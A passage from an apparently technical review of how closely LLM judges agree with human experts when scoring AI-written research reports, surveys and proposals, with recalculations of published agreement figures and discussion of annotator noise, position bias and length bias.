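The printed figures suggest a different calculation, though. Without the reference report, RACE's agreement was 66.56%, which isn't a possible share of 300 pairs, because 199 matches would give 66.33% and 200 would give 66.67%. All the agreement figures fit a total of 900. Perhaps Du and colleagues compared the judge with each of the three experts separately. In that case the comparison with 68.44% is fair, and the judge did a little better than a typical expert. They may instead have run the judge three times against the average, in which case the objection still applies.

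In either case the lead is small, about nine pairs in 300. The sampling error on the judge's figure alone is at least 2.6 points, and it is larger in practice because the six pairs from each task share the same four reports.

The experts' verdicts also have limits. Each expert spent about an hour and a half on four reports, or about 22 minutes per report, while Du and colleagues write elsewhere that a thorough review typically takes 30 to 60 minutes. On 13 of the 50 tasks, the four reports' average scores differed by less than would be expected by chance, given how much the experts disagreed. The agreement figures include these tasks, even though the experts had no detectable common ranking for the judge to match.

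Du and colleagues also tested versions of RACE with parts removed or changed. In the next table, "Within tasks" is the correlation with the experts' scores on each task, averaged over all tasks except the 13 just mentioned.

| Version | Agreement on pairs | Correlation across four systems | Correlation within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 71.33% | 0.995 | 0.60 |
| No weights | 71.11% | 0.997 | 0.59 |
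| Target and reference swapped | 69.56% | 0.972 | 0.57 |
| Same criteria for every task | 68.33% | 0.987 | 0.58 |
| No reference report | 66.56% | 0.975 | 0.58 |
| Plain scoring prompt | 58.89% | 0.989 | 0.40 |

The weights, which take the judge several runs to set, make almost no difference. The reference report adds nearly five points of agreement, and criteria written for the task add three. Some of the gain over the plain prompt probably comes from breaking ties, because averaging many criteria rarely gives two reports the same score.

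The correlation across systems is nearly useless for choosing between these methods because it rests on only four data points. The plain prompt scores 0.989 on it but gets two in five pairs wrong. A judge can correctly rank four systems of very different strength and still be unreliable at picking the better of two reports.

### Ranking three reports without a reference

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* uses a judge, GPT-4o, that reads one report at a time without a reference and scores five aspects of its quality from 0 to 4. After the researchers adjusted the prompt, these scores differed from the experts' averages by 0.72 on average, or 18% of the scale. They measured this on the same 120 reports they had used to adjust the prompt, so the error on other reports is probably a little larger. Even 0.72 is large compared with the differences between the four commercial systems in the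 study, whose average overall scores ranged from 2.93 to 3.54.

A single overall score can be misleading. Gemini's reports averaged at least 3.15 each on comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity and insight, but 2.93 on overall quality, the lowest of the four systems. The researchers suspect a bias against long reports, since Gemini's were the longest at about 9,200 tokens. Gemini had come first under RACE a few months earlier. The two results don't contradict each other, because the questions, judge and product version all differed. However, only RACE used Gemini's own reports as the standard.

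To score repetition, the judge instead compares up to 30 pairs of paragraphs from the report and rates how much the two paragraphs in each pair overlap, because judges often miss repetition when they read a whole report at once. Its repetition scores differed from the experts' by only 0.31 on the same scale.

A separate test is more useful for assessing how well the judge compares reports of similar quality. The researchers generated three reports for each of the 120 questions, asked experts to rank them, and derived the judge's ranking from its quality and repetition scores. They report that the two rankings matched exactly in 61.11% of cases. Guessing would match 17% of the time, because three reports can be ordered in six ways. The judge ordered at most 87% of the pairs correctly, a figure that assumes every wrong ranking had only two neighboring reports swapped.

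But 61.11% can't be a share of 120 rankings either, because 73 matches make 60.83% and 74 make 61.67%. It equals 220 out of 360. If three experts ranked each set and the researchers compared the judge with each expert, guessing would still succeed 17% of the time, so 61.11% is a good result. If the 360 are pairs of reports, three for each question, guessing would succeed about half the time, and the result is weak. The phrase "exact match" fits the first reading better, but the figure is too ambiguous to be strong evidence.

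### Different formats for different qualities

Wang and colleagues' benchmark has 100 questions, which specify the audience and scope where appropriate. It scores six qualities separately, using more than one format. The final scores are averages from two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. A pilot study also included Claude 4 Sonnet, but its agreement with experts was low and inconsistent. The agreement figures below come from a presentation by Wang and colleagues.

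| Quality | What the judge does | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Answers yes or no to a list of ten common faults | 98.3% |
| Coverage | Answers yes or no to a list written for the question | 100.0% |
| Consistency | Looks for contradictions and counts them | 82.0% |
| Citation association | Looks for claims that lack a citation | 85.9% |
| Citation accuracy | Checks claims against the cited pages | 87.1% |
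| Analysis depth | Compares the report with a reference report | 92.5% |

They first tried asking for a single rating from 0 to 10, with a description of what each score meant. Agreement with people stayed below 60% for every quality, even with their best judges. They read the judges' explanations and found that judges with a good overall impression of a report rarely examined it in detail, so the judges missed errors and gave inflated scores. Asking a judge to count contradictions makes it look for them.

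Depth is the only quality the judge assesses by pairwise comparison. Wang and colleagues chose the formats through preliminary experiments and then a study with human readers. Comparison probably suits depth because no one can list good insights in advance. A checklist can easily include charging as a topic for a report on buses, but it is hard to list every useful conclusion the report might draw about it. A second report gives the judge something concrete to compare the analysis with.

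The reference reports come from Open Deep Research, an open-source system running on GPT-5. Wang and colleagues' project page gives each system's win rate against these reports. DeerFlow+, which also runs on GPT-5, won 63.3% of its comparisons and Gemini Deep Research won 55.2%. GPT-5 with plain web search won 28.4%, and 11 of the 17 systems won less than 10%. Unlike RACE scores, win rates separate systems well when the systems are close to the reference, but can't distinguish a weak system from a very weak one. Manus and GPT-4.1 both won no comparisons, though Manus may well be better.

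Such one-sided results also make the 92.5% agreement less impressive. Averaged over the 17 systems, the reference won about 87% of the comparisons, so a judge that always preferred the reference would agree with the two judges that often. If the pairs in the human study were similarly one-sided, most of the agreement came from easy cases.

Self-preference might also have affected the results, because GPT-5 wrote the reference reports and is one of the two judges. But it can't explain everything, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is the other judge and its own reports, written with web search, won only 0.5% of their comparisons. The judges didn't simply reward length either. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 Deep Research wrote longer reports than Open Deep Research, yet o3's reports won only 13.3% of their comparisons.

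### Checklists

A judge can score a whole report at once, which is called *holistic* judging, or judge its parts separately, which is called *fine-grained* judging. The most common fine-grained method is a checklist. To score coverage, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 draft a checklist for each question, which experts then reviewed and corrected. The checklist for a question about the US electric vehicle market has eight items, such as whether the report gives data for the current year and whether it identifies the main obstacles.

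These items are easy to judge, which helps explain the 100% agreement, but most test only whether a subject appears. A report on the town's buses would pass an item on winter range even if the range it gave was wrong by half. DeepResearch Bench II, the successor to the benchmark behind RACE, is designed to avoid this. Its 9,430 criteria come from articles by experts, and the judge can apply them without relying on its own knowledge of the field. Experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria, or about two and a half minutes on each. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) instead adds checklists to the original tasks, with the aim of making the scores more precise and easier to reproduce.

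A checklist still needs a judge that applies it correctly. In the DualGraph study, Shi and colleagues showed annotators the judge's reasoning before they reviewed its verdicts on 254 criteria. This is a weaker test than asking people to reach their own verdicts. People who have just read a plausible explanation are inclined to accept it, and may not search the report for a passage that the judge overlooked. If a judge is wrong on 20 of 100 criteria and reviewers notice half of these errors, measured agreement will be 90%, although the judge is right on only 80%.

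In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) test checklist judging on a much larger scale, with 144 questions and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 for each report. They build a tree of related subjects by following links up to three steps out from a Wikipedia article, and keep ten of the tree's main branches for each question. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a research question from these branches and turns every link into a criterion for whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. The system under test sees only the question.

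Keeping the tree allows two scores that a simple count can't give. *Breadth* measures how many of the main directions a report covers, and *depth* measures how far it follows chains of related facts. A report that touches all ten branches once may satisfy as many criteria as one that follows two branches to the end. GLM 5.2 scored 44.6 on breadth and 47.1 on depth, while Perplexity Sonar Deep Research scored 40.0 and 54.1. Their overall scores, which use the geometric mean of breadth and depth for each question, were similar, at 45.3 and 46.1.

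"Depth" means something different here than in LiveResearchBench. A report can earn credit for following a long chain of facts without drawing any conclusion from them, while a sharp argument from a few facts earns little. The tree also fixes in advance what counts as relevant. A good answer may go in a direction that Wikipedia's links don't, so the best system's score of 57.0% doesn't mean that it left out 43% of what a reader needed. That system, Claude Opus 5, is related to the model that chose the links and wrote the criteria, and part of its lead may come from similarities in what the two models select as relevant.

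The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Huang and colleagues then count only "satisfied" as covered. Judges and people may differ on whether a criterion is partially satisfied or not satisfied, and merging these two verdicts removes such disagreements. For example, if a judge and a person disagree on 14 of 100 criteria, and eight of those disagreements are between "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", merging raises agreement from 86% to 94%. However, a report that explains half of a relationship then gets no more credit than one that never mentions it.

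People reviewed 3,695 of the judge's verdicts for Huang and colleagues, who report a macro-F1 of 0.893 against the human labels. F1 combines how often the judge is right when it uses a label with how many of the cases that should get that label it finds. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all the labels, so a judge can't score well just by always choosing the most common one. With two labels, a judge that makes ten errors in 100 verdicts would typically score about 0.9.

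High agreement on single criteria doesn't show that experts would call the same reports deep. To test that, experts would have to rate depth without seeing the tree. An error rate of one in ten also means about 30 wrong verdicts per report, and some affect the score more than others. When the judge wrongly marks a link near the root of the tree as missing, the report also loses part of its depth credit for everything it covers further along that branch.

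## How often experts agree with each other and with the judge

Nearly all the agreement figures so far treat human verdicts as correct, but two experts who read the same pair of reports often prefer different ones, and a judge can't agree with both when they differ. To interpret a judge's agreement figure, readers need to know how often the experts agreed with each other, and whether the figure measures agreement on single reports or on a ranking of systems over many questions.

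### Five experts and 600 pairs

Hwang and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 computer-science questions. It belongs to a suite of tests for research agents that Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) released as *AstaBench*. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads one report at a time and scores it on four metrics:

- *answer recall*, the share of the points in a question-specific rubric that the report covers
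- *answer relevance*, the share of its paragraphs that directly address the question
- *citation precision*
- *citation recall*

The overall score is the average of the four scores. Hwang and colleagues compared the two reports' overall scores to get a pairwise verdict. They counted close scores as ties, and chose the cutoff so that the judge tied about as often as the experts did. The study therefore tests pointwise scoring, although its results are about pairs.

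Hwang and colleagues recruited five experts through the freelance platform Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to compare reports directly. For each question, an expert read reports from three systems, out of a pool of six, and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. Each ranking contains three pairs, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs, and two experts judged each pair.

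The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. The judge matched an expert on 51.6%.

Both figures are close to 50%, which can be above chance because the verdicts include ties. If each expert called a tie on a fifth of pairs, random verdicts in the same proportions would agree only 36% of the time. On that assumption, Cohen's kappa is about 0.30 between the experts and 0.24 between judge and expert, which is low but clearly above chance.

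The experts also rarely picked opposite winners. If the looser rule that raises their agreement to 82.9% counts pairs where only one expert called a tie as full agreement, they picked opposite winners on 17% of all pairs. If the rule excludes those pairs, they did so on 11% of all pairs. Either way, in most of their disagreements one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner.

Even when both experts gave the same verdict on a pair, the judge matched them only 62.4% of the time, so the experts' disagreements do not account for all of its errors. Other judges did little better on the full set. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5, agreement ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement without reasoning, but fell to 53.3% when it reasoned first.

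### From single reports to a ranking of systems

Averaging each system's scores over questions brought the judge a little closer to the experts. Kendall's tau-b between judge and experts was 0.25 for single reports and 0.40 for systems.

| System | Experts' rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA, small version | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| Storm | 4 | 4 |
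| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The judge and the experts both ranked six systems, and they disagree on the order of four of the 15 possible pairs. Three of those four involve Elicit, a commercial research assistant that the judge put second and the experts fifth. Hwang and colleagues had converted all reports to one format so that the experts would not favor a familiar style, and they suspect that the conversion made Elicit's reports harder to read. If so, the experts penalized a presentation problem that none of the judge's four metrics covers.

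Without Elicit, tau-b for systems rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and from 0.60 to 1.00 on the pairs where the experts agreed. Agreement on single pairs rises from 51.6% to 58.9%, slightly above the experts' agreement with each other, which is 57.0% without Elicit. But leaving out the system with the most disagreement is bound to improve the figures. A new set of systems could easily include a system like Elicit, and nobody would know in advance which one it was.

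The system-level figures are also very imprecise. The rankings in the table give a tau-b of 0.47, not 0.40. Two rankings of six systems without ties cannot give 0.40, so that figure may be an average over two halves of the data. A random ranking of six systems would reach 0.47 or more about 14% of the time.

Agreement depended heavily on which systems Hwang and colleagues compared.

| Systems compared | Expert with expert | Judge with expert |
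|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA and Perplexity (first and last) | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| ScholarQA, OpenAI and Perplexity | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The experts' top three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| ScholarQA and its small version | 55.3% | 43.4% |

The judge agreed with experts more often than experts agreed with each other when the systems were far apart, and less often when the systems were close. If the six systems appeared equally often, each two-system comparison rests on about 40 pairs, but a gap of 40 points is too large to be due to chance. Because agreement depends on how far apart the systems are, figures from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Hwang and colleagues list three other benchmarks, on which experts agreed with each other 68% to 84% of the time and with the judge 50% to 75% of the time. Those studies compared three or four systems, not six, and may have treated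 ties differently.

### Near-experts and deep experts

Hwang and colleagues ran two further experiments in which the experts both ranked the reports and rated them on the four metrics, because an overall preference doesn't show whether the judge scored each metric well. In the *near-expert* setting, four experts each took five benchmark questions in or near their own field, which gave 60 pairs. In the *deep-expert* setting, all five experts each wrote five questions on subjects they knew intimately, often from their own research, which gave 75 pairs.

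The table compares the judge's scores with the experts' overall ranking and with their ratings of the same metric.

| Judge's score | Near-experts' ranking | Near-experts' rating | Deep experts' ranking | Deep experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
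| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Answer recall looks useless when compared with the experts' overall rankings, but much better when compared with their ratings of whether the report covered what they expected. The judge may be measuring coverage reasonably well while the experts give it little weight in their rankings. The experts also weighted the metrics differently. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to citation recall.

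On the overall score, the judge matched near-experts more often than it matched deep experts. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model has enough knowledge to estimate how a general researcher would assess a report, but can't reproduce a deep expert's judgement. This is plausible, because someone who knows the literature may expect particular papers and stronger support for a claim. The judge's agreement on citation recall was also ten points lower with deep experts than with near-experts.

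But the evidence for this is weak. The judge agreed with the experts on 39 of 60 pairs in the first setting and 43 of 75 in the deep-expert setting, a difference of 7.7 points with a standard error of about 8.4. The settings also differed in more than expertise, since the deep experts wrote their own questions and one more person took part. On answer relevance, agreement rose with expertise, although the correlation hardly changed. However, Hwang and colleagues had no access to Elicit for the deep-expert setting and replaced it with another system, Falcon. That change should have raised agreement, so the fall in agreement does favor the conclusion.

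In a follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 passages from 20 reports. They and the judge had disagreed about the relevance of each passage, and the experts were shown the judge's reasons where available. They insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts more often switched to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

This result is another reason to doubt studies that show people the judge's reasoning before asking for their view. In one such study, by Shi and colleagues, annotators found the judge's score and reasoning reasonable in 97.5% of individual reviews.

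When experts checked citations in Hwang and colleagues' main experiments, they chose which claims to check, so they and the judge often looked at different ones. For a more direct comparison, 15 researchers in a follow-up assessed 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. They agreed with the judge on 69% of claims and 75% of citations. In 85% of the disagreements over claims, the judge accepted a claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. By the researchers' standard, the judge was therefore too lenient on about a quarter of all claims.

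### The limit set by noisy experts

If experts make mistakes, even a perfect judge will sometimes disagree with them. The estimate for DeepResearch Bench rested on a standard model of noisy annotators, which *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) also describes. Solving its formula for $q$, the chance that an expert picks the better report, gives each expert's accuracy from the share of agreement $a$:

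$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

With 68% agreement, each expert is right on $(1 + \sqrt{0.36})/2$, or 80%. A perfect judge matches an expert only when the expert is right, which is 80% of the time. A judge that is right with probability $j$ matches an expert with probability

$$m = jq + (1-j)(1-q)$$

The table shows how the same judge would score against experts of different reliability.

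| Two experts agree | Each expert is right | A perfect judge matches an expert | A judge that is right 70% of the time matches an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 68% | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| 82% | 90% | 90% | 66% |

A judge that matches experts 62% of the time may therefore be somewhat better than it looks.

The result assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If two experts tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both trust a confident tone, they will sometimes agree on the worse report. Each is then right less than 80% of the time. A judge with the same bias can match them more than 80% of the time without being more accurate than they are.

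*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that two equally accurate annotators can't be right more often than the square root of their agreement rate. The proof doesn't require the annotators to be independent, and it also applies with more than two options. It assumes only that one annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right when the other is right. The limit is 82% for 68% agreement and 74% for the 55.0% agreement in the ScholarQA-CS2 study.

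A rough estimate for that study needs a formula with three options. If an expert who errs is equally likely to choose either of the two wrong verdicts, the experts agree with probability

$$q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{2} = 0.55$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.71. The judge's 51.6% agreement then implies that it was right on about 65% of pairs. The model also predicts how often the judge should match the experts on pairs where they agreed, and the answer is 62%. Hwang and colleagues observed 62.4%.

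This fits well, but the model counts every disagreement as a mistake by at least one expert. Experts can also disagree because they want different things from a report, as when one values citations and another values coverage. In that case no single verdict is correct, and the judge should be told whose preferences to follow.

### What averaging removes

Averaging over many questions removes much of the noise in a judge's verdicts. Suppose system A writes the better report on 65% of questions, and the judge picks the better report 70% of the time, whichever system wrote it. System A wins when it is better and the judge is right, or when it is worse and the judge is wrong:

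$$0.65 \times 0.70 + 0.35 \times 0.30 = 0.56$$

The judge's errors lower A's expected win rate from 65% to 56%. After 100 questions, the standard error of the win rate is 5 points, and there is about a 13% chance that A has won half or fewer. After 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 points and that chance is below 1%. A perfect judge would need about 60 questions to give the same confidence as this judge gives with 400.

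Averaging doesn't help if the errors favor one system. Suppose the judge likes B's style. It picks the better report 60% of the time when A wrote it and 90% of the time when B did. Its overall accuracy is almost the same as before, at 70.5%, but A's win rate becomes

$$0.65 \times 0.60 + 0.35 \times 0.10 = 0.425$$

The worse system now leads, and after 400 questions its lead is three standard errors. A published margin of error doesn't rule this out. *AstaBench*, for instance, reports that OpenAI Deep Research scores 79.4 ± 1.4 on ScholarQA-CS2, but that margin reflects random variation in the scores, not a preference that affects all of them.

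Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found both patterns in short chatbot answers. Five judges compared answers in 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena, each in both orders, and their verdicts were checked against users' votes. Agreement on single battles was low for every judge, with a median kappa of 0.22. This slightly understates agreement because Han and Kim excluded battles that users called a tie, so a judge's tie could never match. Agreement with the users' ranking of nine systems varied far more between judges. Tau-b was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. Han and Kim had predicted a median tau-b above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

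They then measured how many verdicts each judge needed to identify the system users preferred in 23 pairs with a clear gap. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while on eight pairs it took 50 or more of the users' own votes. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 pairs even with the largest sample available, which was at most 100 verdicts, because its win rates were on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it.

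Comparing the judges with each other gave only limited protection against errors, and without the human votes nobody could have told which of them to trust. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs, including the one they got wrong. Haiku and Luna reached the same clear conclusion on only eight pairs, and were right on seven of them.

System-level agreement can also depend on the field. *Before the Action* (2026) compares one judge's rankings of 16 models with rankings based on 1,500 expert verdicts on research hypotheses. Agreement was strong in financial analysis and social science but lower in biomedical science, and in one field the judge placed a model seven ranks away from where the experts did.

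### Human literature reviews

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a case of bias in texts much closer to research reports. They collected about 3,000 judgements of literature reviews on AI topics from 105 experts, who had experience writing AI papers and judged topics in their own areas. The experts compared anonymous drafts two at a time, in random order, on coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall utility. The drafts came from nine AI systems and from people.

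For 500 of these battles, Zhao and colleagues also asked a language model, Qwen3-235B, to compare the drafts.

| Quality | Judge with expert | Expert with expert | Judge with another judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Support for claims | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall utility | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

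Expert error can't explain why the judge's agreement with experts on overall utility is only 60.6%. By the two-option formula, experts who agree with each other on 86.1% of pairs are each right about 93% of the time, so a perfect judge would match them far more often. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, which keeps the judge below 100% by giving it half credit whenever the expert called a tie or found both drafts bad.

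All five expert figures are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that they come from only 36 comparisons, or from 18 scored with half credit. With 36 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval around 86.1% would run from about 71% to 95%. The gap between 86.1% and the judge's 60.6% is still too large to be due to chance.

The second judge in the table is DeepSeek-V3.2. If both judges were right on about 63% of pairs and erred independently, they would agree on 53%. They agreed on 74.7%, so they must have made many of the same errors. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

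The experts ranked the human drafts first for overall utility, and AI systems won only 23.0% of their decisive comparisons with them. Qwen3-235B ranked the same drafts eighth out of ten. Zhao and colleagues interpret Qwen3-235B's low ranking as a bias towards the fluent style of language models. The difference may instead arise because some experts recognized the human drafts, since the topics came from widely cited surveys in their own areas.

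The judge was much better at ranking the AI systems. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.467 with the experts for overall utility. The published ratings give a correlation of 0.97 for the nine AI systems alone, with only two pairs of neighboring systems changing places. Including the human drafts lowers it to 0.64. That is still above the reported 0.467, perhaps because the reported figure uses only the 500 sampled battles. So the judge could rank AI systems almost correctly and still be badly wrong about whether any of them writes better reviews than people do.

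Newer judges did better with the same kind of prompt. The correlation for overall utility was 0.770 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhao and colleagues also built LitJudge, which adds expert verdicts on similar drafts to the prompt, along with research gaps taken from human-written reviews. LitJudge raised Qwen3-235B's correlation to 0.792 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 0.976. Adding the same number of random examples to Qwen3-235B's prompt raised the correlation to only 0.634.

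Much of LitJudge's gain could come from simply ranking human drafts higher. Its prompt presents passages from human reviews as good work, and its examples show experts' verdicts, many of which presumably favor human drafts. This change would correct the ranking but would not necessarily make the judge better at comparing two AI-written reviews.

### Order and length in research proposals

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to research proposals, which are shorter than most research reports and describe work not yet done. In the study, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons of proposals from 24 AI systems. Experts agreed with each other on 56.8% of comparisons of overall quality. The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The two figures are inconsistent, because with the published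 shares of wins and ties, 56.8% agreement on three separate labels would give an alpha of about 0.27.

The 14 judges that Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested scored between 59.5% and 72.6% on overall quality, where guessing would score 50.6%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best. These scores can't be compared directly with the experts' 56.8%, because the two calculations may treat ties and repeated votes differently. Nearly all the judges did worst on feasibility, where a proposal can look practical but depend on data that doesn't exist. Only three judges exceeded 60% on feasibility.

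For 11 of the judges, the researchers also ran 500 comparisons in both orders. The table shows five of them.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Score, original order | Score, swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 92.5% | 66.9% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2 (Thinking) | 83.8% | 70.2% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.3% | 67.8% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 62.6% | 60.9% |

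DeepSeek V3.2 changed its verdict on more than a quarter of the pairs after the swap, but its score barely changed because about as many verdicts became correct as became wrong. A stable score over 500 pairs doesn't mean that individual verdicts are stable. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate either, since Qwen3-Max was the most consistent of the 11 judges but not the most accurate.

An inconsistent judge can still be useful on the pairs where it gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that contradicts itself on a pair earns about half a point for it on average, which implies that GPT-4o was right on about 76% of the pairs where it was consistent, and Qwen3-Max on about 68%. However, GPT-4o was consistent on fewer than half the pairs, and those were probably the easier ones.

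Unlike most tests of length bias, the length test includes a human comparison. In battles between systems of similar strength, experts preferred the longer proposal on overall quality 55.8% of the time, and judges 58.9%. The judges' preference for length was stronger than the experts' on significance (62.0% against 55.6%) but weaker on feasibility (50.9% against 56.5%). Most of the judges' apparent length bias on overall quality is therefore a preference the experts share, perhaps because longer proposals contain more detail.

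### Ten pairs of AI-written research reports

A smaller study, *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), reports a result more favorable to the judge. An AI system developed research ideas, ran small experiments and wrote up the results, and GPT-5.5 then compared the reports. To check GPT-5.5's judgments, the researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of 10 pairs of reports using the judge's criteria, so every pair had five human verdicts.

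GPT-5.5 matched 68% of the individual verdicts, while two people who read the same pair agreed 58% of the time. It also matched the majority verdict on 8 of the 10 pairs.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being unusually good, because a judge that usually sides with the majority disagrees only with the minority. The published figures even show how high the judge could have scored. If every participant had to name a winner, five people can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and the ten possible pairings of those five then contain 10, 6 or 4 agreements. Only two combinations of splits fit all three published results:

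| Pairs split 5–0 | Pairs split 4–1 | Pairs split 3–2 | Most verdicts any judge could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 36 of 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 38 of 50 |

The judge matched 34 of 50 (68%), close to the maximum of 72% or 76%. If the maximum was 72%, the majority on seven of the ten pairs would have reversed had one person changed sides.

Ten pairs are too few to show that the judge is better than a typical expert. Artiles and colleagues give a 95% interval of 54% to 80% for the judge's 68%, which includes the 58% for people. Xu and colleagues also provide a test for this situation. A judge outperforms the average annotator if its agreement with the majority exceeds an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy. For five annotators who agree 58% of the time, the limit is

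$$\sqrt{\frac{5 + 20 \times 0.58}{25}} = 0.81$$

The judge's 8 out of 10 is just below that, before any allowance for sampling error.

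## Judging documents of about nine thousand tokens

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench to test judges on documents longer than chatbot answers. It contains 1,966 texts, averaging about 9,250 tokens, from six datasets that each include human judgements.

| Dataset | Texts | Median tokens | The judge's task | Source of the human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports in Chinese | 9,600 | Score one report | Three experts |
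| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports in Chinese and English | 9,600 | Score one report | Two annotators, or three if they differ widely |
| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer-science topics | 35,900 | Rank four surveys | Two experts |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 526 pieces of creative writing | 2,200 | Compare two pieces | Professional writing evaluators |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked answers to problems | 1,700 | Decide whether the answer is correct | At least two annotators |
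| MA | 120 medical reviews | 4,500 | Compare two reviews | Eight people with medical backgrounds |

Lengths vary widely around the average. Creative pieces and worked answers make up 43% of the texts and are mostly short, while the surveys are several times longer than a typical research report.

Five of the datasets already existed. Chen and colleagues made RealDeepResearch themselves because the public reports from DeepResearch Bench are plain text in one language, without tables, figures or layout. They wrote 40 tasks in 12 disciplines and worded each in four ways: a clear request, a weakened one, one without clear criteria, and one with superficial appeals to authority and hidden logical flaws. Gemini, Grok, Mita and Perplexity answered every version, which gave 16 Word documents per task. The annotators scored each document from 0 to 10 on logical structure, presentation and bias.

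The annotators' average scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.76. Roughly speaking, 76% of the variation in those averages reflects differences between documents, and the rest differences between annotators. For a single annotator, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.76/(2 − 0.76), or about 0.61. These scores can separate good reports from poor ones, but they are less reliable for comparing two reports of similar quality.

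### Accuracy in four settings

Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges: Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Qwen3-32B ran with and without reasoning, making eight judge configurations. Each configuration judged the texts in four settings: with a plain prompt, with a rubric, with reference material such as a correct answer or an expert's report, and with both a rubric and reference material.

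Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same text as the experts. For VerifyBench, it is the share of answers that the judge correctly labels as right or wrong. The table gives averages over the eight configurations.

| Dataset | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 54.5% | 70.8% | 62.6% | 70.3% |
| RealDeepResearch | 40.5% | 47.8% | 40.9% | 46.5% |
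| SurGE, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| SurGE, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| VerifyBench | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| MA | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Accuracy averaged 56.3% across the 32 combinations of judge and setting. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.2%, and only 12 exceeded 60%.

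Chen and colleagues report that reference material gave the best average result, but most of its advantage comes from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct answer to the problem. For ranking documents by quality, a rubric helped slightly more than a reference. Without VerifyBench and the creative writing, which has no references, average accuracy is 51.9% with the plain prompt, 53.8% with a reference and 55.5% with a rubric.

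Qwen3-32B's accuracy, averaged over the plain prompt and the other three settings, fell from 57.5% without reasoning to 52.4% with it. GPT-5.2 scored only 45.9% with the plain prompt, perhaps because it didn't reason. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every run, and GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting when its reasoning effort is "none", according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists "none" as the default.

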